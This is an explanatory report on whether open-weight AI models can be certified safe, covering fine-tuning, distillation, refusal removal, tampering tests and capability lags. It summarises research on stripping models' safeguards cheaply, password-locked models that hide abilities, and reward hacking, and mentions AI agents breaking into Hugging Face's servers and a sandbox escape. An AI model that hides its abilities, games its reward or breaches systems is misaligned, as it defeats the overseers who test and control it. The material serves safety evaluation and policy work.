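# Can open-weight AI models be certified safe before release? Pre-release testing, fine-tuning and modified models

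## What an open release hands over, and what a safety claim could mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China release leading models in this form, and Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States have released some of theirs. Before release, a developer can test such a model for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that the developer's own policy or a law treats as grounds for restriction, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and the result may do things that the original could not. Whether anyone can certify the release as safe depends on which of those later versions the certificate has to cover.

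### Weights, and what usually stays behind

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The weight files can be very large. Those for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-2026, total about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

People often call these models "open source", which in software means that anyone can read and rebuild the program. Most releases don't allow that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, notes that companies usually keep the datasets and the training pipeline, and it treats openness as a spectrum. OLMo is near the open end because its developer, the research institute AI2, publishes training data and code along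 with the weights. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that none of them supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Someone with only the weights can run and modify the model but cannot directly check what data it was trained on. This makes it hard to verify a developer's claim to have removed dangerous material before training.

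There are still good reasons to release weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study a model's internals. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

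### Ways to change a released model

A derivative model is one that somebody makes by altering or further training a released model. Five methods matter most:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen set of example requests and the answers the trainer wants.
- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trainer needs a way to score answers but need not write them.
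- Continued pretraining resumes training on large amounts of raw text. It adds knowledge, where fine-tuning may only change behaviour.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models by averaging or similar arithmetic, with little or no new training.

The resources needed to train a model further vary widely. A June 2026 newsletter article, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, describes fine-tuning that adapts a model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Such methods train only a small set of parameters. At the other end, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which attributes every gain to post-training, the stage that follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning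 and reinforcement learning. Z.ai had a developer's staff and computers, so this case doesn't show what a small group could do, but it does show that a finished model can sometimes be improved considerably without changing its base.

Distillation complicates testing differently, because the ability it adds comes from outside the released model. It is also the subject of a political dispute. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by large-scale distillation from US models. Moonshot had not responded when Business Standard published *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

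### Capability and refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who removes the refusals regains access to whatever the weights already contained about weapons or hacking, without teaching the model anything new.

Refusals can be easy to get around in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards hardly impeded its work on recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal. AISI adds that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

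Ready-made versions with refusals removed are also easy to find. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has one, and Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for them. Garraghan sells protection against such models, and the number of search results doesn't measure how well they work. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also put the number of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands.

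A model can score low on a test of dangerous capability because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability but refuses to use it. If the ability is missing, someone has to add it. If the model only refuses, someone may remove the refusals within a week of release, and the low score would no longer describe what the model does.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but people could keep using and sharing the copies they have. Tse and colleagues note that a company can release a closed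 model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. It can publish a corrected version, but that helps only those who choose to install it.

Filters and monitoring fail for a related reason. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, so every request passes through the developer's checks, and the developer can suspend any user's account. Anthropic suspended accounts in 2026 when it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. With an open-weight model, the person who holds the files decides which software runs around them. A developer can publish a good filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think that worthwhile, but a user can leave it out and the developer won't know.

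Hardware requirements limit the misuse of open models to some extent. Mozilla's configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI processors, so most people who could download the model couldn't run it themselves. Many will use it through a hosting company, which can apply its own filters and bans. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. That seems right for now, but it depends on the price of computing and applies much less to smaller models.

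### Three claims a developer could make

"This model is safe to release" can mean at least three things, which we distinguish using notation introduced for this report. C(M, B) is the highest dangerous-capability score that anyone can obtain from model M by modifying it with a budget of up to B. The score comes from a stated test and could be, for example, the share of a set of cyberattack tasks that the model completes. The modification budget B combines the money, computing power, data and skill available for altering the model into a single sum. Ordinary prompting uses none of this budget. T is the capability threshold, the score at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra safeguards or forbids release.

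| Claim | In notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe as released | C(M, 0) < T | Nobody gets a dangerous score from M without altering it |
| Safe within a budget | C(M, B) < T, for a stated B | Nobody who spends up to B gets a dangerous score |
| Adds little | C(M, B) − C(M′, B) is small | M gives little more than M′, the best alternative people already have, for the same spending |

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the safety threshold is 50. The model solves 20 tasks as released and 60 after $10,000 of fine-tuning. It is safe as released but not within a budget of $10,000, although it may be safe within a budget of $1,000. If an older public model reaches 58 for the same $10,000, the new release adds only two tasks. Its developer could truthfully say that it adds little, even though a malicious user could make either model dangerous.

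A budget of "up to B" includes spending nothing, so C can only rise or stay level as B grows. A developer who shows that a model is safe within a budget has therefore also shown that it is safe as released, but the reverse does not follow. The claim that a release adds little is independent of both. Developers call this added risk marginal risk, and some use it to decide whether to release a model. Whether the claim is true depends on what M′ is. A closed model counts in that comparison only for the capabilities its safeguards let users reach.

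### Why no certificate can cover every budget

Most people would like a claim of safety within a budget B, preferably with no limit on B, but no developer can make that claim without a limit.

Write S for the cost of building M from scratch, and C(∅, B) for the best score that someone with budget B could reach starting from no model at all. Then

C(∅, B) ≤ C(M, B) ≤ C(∅, B + S).

The left side holds because a person who has downloaded M can ignore it and train a new model. The right side holds because a person without M could spend S to rebuild it and then B to change it. The download is therefore worth at most S, the cost of making M.

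Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Someone who modifies the model using one per cent of that compute gets, at best, a result that would have taken 101 times their budget without it. The advantage falls to at most a factor of 2 when their budget equals the original training run, and 1.1 when it is ten times as large. So as the budget B approaches and passes the original training compute S, the score depends less and less on the starting model. If anyone can build a dangerous model at all, then at some budget C(∅, B), the score reached without a starting model, reaches the danger threshold T. At that budget, C(M, B) also reaches T for every model M, including one that is useless for any harmful purpose.

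The argument is crude. It counts computing power but leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and it assumes that others know how to rebuild M with the computing power its developer used. A dangerous model may also take far more computing power to build than M did. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 13 times as much as training gpt-oss-120b, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The unlimited certificate still fails despite these problems, but at a different point.

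Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Their claim is the more worrying of the two because it rests on experience with real models and because "enough" may be a tiny fraction of S, as it plainly is for refusal training. Tamper resistance is the amount of training it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights, and researchers are trying to increase it. A useful certificate would name a training budget well below S and give evidence that the model stays under the threshold within that budget.

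### How close open models are to the frontier

How much these claims matter depends on how capable open models have become. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it.

Open-weight models trail closed models by a few months on general ability. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and at four months in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months in September from data on how long a task models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day the first closed model with an equal or better score became publicly available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out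 on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so the 64-day figure does not prove that the gap is closing. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

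The lag in cyber capability, which bears more directly on dangerous uses, looks longer. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

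The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 to be well short of the strongest closed US models on cyber tasks, though probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Kimi K3 soon overtook it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, The Decoder reported, and Kimi K3 trailed them by a wide margin, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since AISI's estimate.

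A model some months behind can still do damage. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet shipped to users.

Most of these comparisons use models mostly as their developers released them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and expects its results to slightly understate what those models can do. In the notation above, the published lags describe C(M, B) with B close to zero.

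## What tests of the released model miss

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test that asks for long written answers, because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology. The copy beat the human experts' score on the same test. The zero was accurate for the model OpenAI released, but it did not show what someone else could get from the same weights.

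### How an ordinary test works

Testers don't want to publish correct answers about weapons, so most tests use stand-in questions or tasks. OpenAI used four biology tests of its own, which cover troubleshooting failed experiments, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, unwritten laboratory know-how and planning attacks. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, and the Gryphon test was the only one on which gpt-oss often refused to answer.

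The tester then decides how to give the model the tasks, including how to word the instructions, whether the model can use tools such as a web browser, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the most out of a model. Two teams can get quite different scores from the same model because one put more work into elicitation.

The tester then scores the model's answers using an answer key, a human expert or another model, and compares the result with a threshold, which usually takes some judgement. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. No test score corresponds directly to that description, so OpenAI weighs the scores together with threat models and available safeguards.

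However carefully a team does all this, it tries only some of the ways to use the model. Write s for the score it gets. In the earlier notation, with C(M, 0) for the unaltered model and C(M, B) for a modification budget of B, and apart from luck in a particular run,

s ≤ C(M, 0) ≤ C(M, B).

The left side holds because other people can use the testers' prompts and may find better ones. The right side holds because, as noted earlier, C never falls as B grows. The test score s is therefore a lower bound on worst-case capability. If s is above the threshold, the worst case is too, but if s is below it, the worst case could be on either side.

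Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testers can't try every possible prompt. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

The bound applies to scores on a given test, and those scores can overstate real danger. A model might pass a multiple-choice biology test and be of little use to an attacker, because picking the right answer from four options is much easier than helping someone through months of laboratory work.

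### Separating knowledge from willingness

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much dangerous capability a model's refusals conceal. It measures the model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards, and the difference is called the safety gap.

It measures knowledge and willingness separately. It tests knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the public benchmark WMDP. The questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them, and the software takes whichever option the model rates as most probable, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused. It tests willingness with 1,111 openly harmful requests, and another model judges whether each reply complies. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call effective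 dangerous capability. A model that answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly and complies with 10 per cent of the requests scores 0.08.

They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the safeguards in several ways. The table gives the biology results for fine-tuning on 51 examples, the only harmful fine-tuning they ran at every size. Each score is the product of their published rates.

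| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Score, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
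| Qwen 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Accuracy hardly changed, except in the smallest Qwen model. The knowledge was already in the models, and the safeguards affected only whether it appeared in their answers. A developer who tested only the released Llama 405B would record a score of 0.03, about the same as for the 3B model. Without safeguards, the larger model scores 0.68 and the smaller one 0.47.

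Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This holds for each family as a whole, but not at every step. Llama 70B has a smaller gap than Llama 8B because the released 70B model already complied with 18 per cent of the requests. In the Qwen family, much of the widening occurs because the larger released models refuse more often, with compliance falling from 75 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 21 per cent at 72 billion. The gap therefore measures how much the safeguards hid. For an open-weight model, the score after the safeguards are removed matters more, because a model that never refuses can be dangerous and have no gap.

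The measure is rough because it assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as the harmless ones in the benchmark, which Dombrowski and colleagues admit may overestimate the danger. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would score about 0.25. The study also covers only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training.

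Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice results. But a direct edit to the weights, which needs no training, left answer quality almost unchanged and raised Llama 8B's compliance on biology from zero to 98 per cent. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks and defences, also measures both refusals and general ability. This matters because a model that complies with everything but can no longer reason well is less useful to an attacker.

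### How cheaply a model loses its refusals

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's customisation service. Training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Up to 100 examples largely removed the refusals of Llama 2, an open-weight model, although its developer had used far more data to train it to refuse.

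They also found that training on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less severely. Dombrowski and colleagues later trained Llama 8B on 50 examples in which every response was safe, many of them refusals, and its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from zero to 74 per cent. With 1,000 such examples it reached 86 per cent. A school or hospital that adapts a model could undo the safeguards by accident, so a developer's refusal tests may not show how even well-meaning customers' versions will behave.

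By 2026, removing a model's safeguards took very little skill. The Financial Times used freely available software to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The software's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this a known problem for all open models and said that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. In its published reply, Google did not say whether those evaluations cover copies with the refusals removed.

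The newspaper's test showed that the model would answer, but it did not show that the answers would help an attacker. Even so, a certificate that relies on refusals offers little assurance if ten minutes of modification is enough to remove them.

Some developers barely use refusals. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber and biology tasks in 2026. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

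That makes GLM-5.2 and Opus hard to compare. The unfinished test of Opus mostly measured its willingness to comply, while GLM-5.2's score is a fairer measure of ability because refusals did not lower it. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, but only against manipulative prompts.

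### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A model can also score low without refusing, because testers haven't found the prompt or training that would bring the ability out. This is hard to study in ordinary models, since nobody knows how much ability the testers have missed.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could test the model with the password.

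The main experiments tested models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, training on one good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

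Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, no matter how many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples written by an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, where testers only need to recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

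So if fine-tuning on good examples fails to bring out an ability, that is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is much weaker when nobody available can do the task well enough to write the examples, which may become common as models improve. The experiment may also make recovery look easier than it usually is. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour into these models shortly before hiding it, and small models that learned the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Because the hidden ability was already present, the experiment did not measure how much ability further training could add.

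### Tampering as a stress test

Che and colleagues directly compared fine-tuning with prompting. They started with Llama 3 8B, which answered 70 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and made 65 versions of it using eight methods of unlearning, which is training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. They tested each version against five attacks that used only prompts and six that tampered with its weights or internal calculations.

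Accuracy fell to between 24 and 32 per cent in the best version from each method, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A developer who stopped testing there would conclude that the knowledge was gone. The prompt attacks would mostly have supported that conclusion, since the best of them raised accuracy to between 27 and 39 per cent.

Six of the eight methods left a model that still worked well for other purposes. On those six, going by the published scores, tampering recovered between 70 per cent and all of the lost accuracy, while prompting recovered between 2 and 30 per cent. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

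Only one method, TAR, resisted most of the fine-tuning, with accuracy reaching 36 per cent after the strongest attack. But this resistance was of little use, because the protected model could barely write fluently and scored 0.12 on a test of conversation where the original scored 0.78.

The strongest attacks trained the models on biology papers, so they may have added new knowledge as well as uncovering existing abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this problem for fine-tuning tests in general, which is why they used models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. Because the attacks used so few examples, most of the gain seems more likely to have come from uncovering existing abilities. The difference hardly matters for a certificate, because someone with a very small budget can get the higher score either way.

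Che and colleagues also propose tampering as a check on models that nobody intends to alter. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The pattern held for 60 of the 65 against an attack that AISI kept secret from the rest of the team. A model that stays under the threshold even after fine-tuning will therefore probably stay under it when people try new prompts.

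Those five exceptions mean that a tampering test can still give a lower result than a clever prompt would. All 65 versions also come from one small model. A short fine-tuning run gives only a lower bound on what a longer or better one would achieve.

### Comparing models after the same training

Weak elicitation can also misrank models by how dangerous they are. In the Safety Gap results, the released Qwen 1.5B scored 0.50 and the released Llama 405B scored 0.03, so the much smaller model looked far more dangerous. After the same fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.68 and Qwen scored 0.53.

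*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports a milder form of this across ordinary benchmarks. Some models have an advantage on a test because they happen to have seen more material like it during training. The paper's remedy, train-before-test, is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material for a benchmark before testing them on it.

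They did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training 1,464 separate versions. They then measured how well the rankings on different benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

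A single underlying factor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in scores before the shared training and 86 per cent after it. The factor closely tracked the computing power used in each model's original training. This suggests that a generally strong model will do well in a specialised field once someone trains it for that field, even if it looked mediocre there when released.

It is uncertain whether this extends to dangerous capabilities. The benchmarks test subjects such as language, mathematics and medicine, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and none involves a long task such as breaking into a network. None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters. A model whose developer deliberately left dangerous material out of the training data might also not fit the pattern. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust a comparison of two open models when neither has been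 trained for the task.

### Which claims the test supports

An ordinary pre-release test can support the claim that a model is safe as released, C(M, 0) < T. How strongly it does so depends on how thoroughly the testers search for better prompts. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around refusals, use none of the modification budget, so a test that stops at the first refusal is inadequate even for this claim. The claim is considerably stronger if a fine-tuned copy also stays below the threshold.

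The same test can disprove the claim that a model is safe within a budget, C(M, B) < T, because a score of T or higher from the released model already breaks the limit. But it can't establish the claim. Supporting it requires someone to spend the budget B effectively on modifying the model.

Comparing models as released doesn't show that a new release adds little beyond existing models. The added capability is C(M, B) − C(M′, B), where M′ is the best existing alternative. Testing the two models as released gives a lower bound on each term, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. The measured difference may be too high or too low, depending on which model refuses more and which one the testers worked harder on. The comparison is informative only if both models are tested with the same modification budget.

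Many developers have published only tests of the model as released. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set a higher standard by requiring a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release to cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

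## How much further training can raise a model's capability

Fine-tuning that removes refusals mostly exposes ability a model already has, but further training can also make the model better at a task. Developers will find these gains harder to rule out, because they depend on somebody else's data, practice tasks and computers. In published cases, the further training has ranged from a few hundred examples to several times the computing power used to train the original model.

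Most of these results are in mathematics and programming. The same methods work in other fields, but the same effort wouldn't necessarily raise a biology score as much as a mathematics score.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing base

DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. A month later it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base. DeepSeek made a first version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model without showing it any worked solutions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, reports that the score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

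DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) sets out in its usual form. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer then receives an "advantage":

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

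DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model under heavy training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

After R1-Zero, DeepSeek brought back a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, partly to make the answers more readable, then continued with reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

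Some of the rise from 15.6 per cent probably came from clearer answers. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may ramble or leave out a clear final answer to a problem it could have solved. Even so, the gain is large. DeepSeek was modifying its own model. Anyone could have downloaded the same base model, but an outsider would have needed comparable engineers and computers to do the same.

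### Distillation from a stronger model

DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families by training them on reasoning and answers that R1 had written. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 70-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed reasoning model, on mathematics and coding.

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. That version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while the distilled one scored 72.6 per cent, not far below R1. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only after the model has found one, whereas a teacher model can supply solutions to problems that the smaller model would almost never solve alone.

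C(M, B), the worst-case score within a budget B, depends partly on which teachers are available. If the teacher is itself an open-weight model, distillation gives no new ability to someone with enough hardware to run the teacher. But it lets the ability run on less hardware, so misuse requires less hardware too.

When the teacher is a closed model, training a student on its answers can transfer ability to a model that lacks the teacher's filters and account bans. The transfer may be incomplete for dangerous subjects, because a teacher that refuses questions about weapons provides no worked answers to them. Its other answers may still teach the student habits of reasoning that help with those questions.

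### Continued training by another company

In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes programming software, launched a coding model called Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot welcomed the launch and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership (reply reproduced in Willison, 2026).

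The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as it took to build the original model. Moonshot's reply mentioned "high-compute" training by Cursor but did not say what share of the total it made up.

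Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of training. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset to add programming knowledge. It then ran reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks, inside a copy of the software that its customers use. The table gives percentage scores on three tests. CursorBench is based on real work by Cursor's engineers, Terminal-Bench on command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual on repairs to public software projects.

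| Test | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor measured it | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The measured gain depends heavily on which starting score is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points above Cursor's result for Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 points above Moonshot's. The two companies ran Kimi K2.5 with different software and instructions, so much of the apparent gain may be a difference in elicitation. The Terminal-Bench gain is large with either starting score, at 14.4 or 10.9 points.

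The 25-point rise on CursorBench is harder to interpret. Cursor wrote the test and trained the model in the same working environment, so some of the rise may come from the model's familiarity with that environment. But Cursor argues that public tests use narrow, over-explained problems whose solutions often leak into training data. CursorBench tasks require changes to a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for the SWE-bench tests, so they may better measure how a model handles long pieces of work.

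Cursor did more additional training for Composer 2.5 in May 2026, starting from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor says that 85 per cent of the model's compute went into additional training, which makes the budget for that training about 5.7S. Scores rose to 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On a harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2, compared with 52.2 for Composer 2. Further training was clearly still bringing gains, but Cursor also changed its methods between the two models, so the extra compute can't explain all of the improvement.

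These budgets are far beyond what a certificate could sensibly cover. By the earlier argument, someone who spends 3S modifying a model gets at best what they could have got by spending 4S without it, an advantage of a third. At 5.7S the advantage is about 18 per cent. Composer is therefore evidence of Cursor's abilities at least as much as Kimi's. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that by mid-2026 Cursor was training its next model from scratch.

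### Training on security exercises

Some researchers have trained open models in hacking, a field that developers treat as dangerous. They based their training data on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models on 486 records of successful attempts by two stronger open models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a larger training set, simulated from people's written solutions without running the exercises.

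The table compares models of two sizes. The easiest test has high-school-level exercises, and the last column combines it with two harder tests. The scores before training were calculated from the gains that CTF-Dojo reports.

| Model | Training examples | Easiest test | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0 | 41.8% | 13.3% |
| CTF-Dojo 8B | 486 | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| Cyber-Zero 8B | 9,464 | 64.8% | 23.2% |
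| Qwen3 14B, before training | 0 | 60.4% | 20.1% |
| CTF-Dojo 14B | 486 | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Cyber-Zero 14B | 9,464 | 73.6% | 29.1% |

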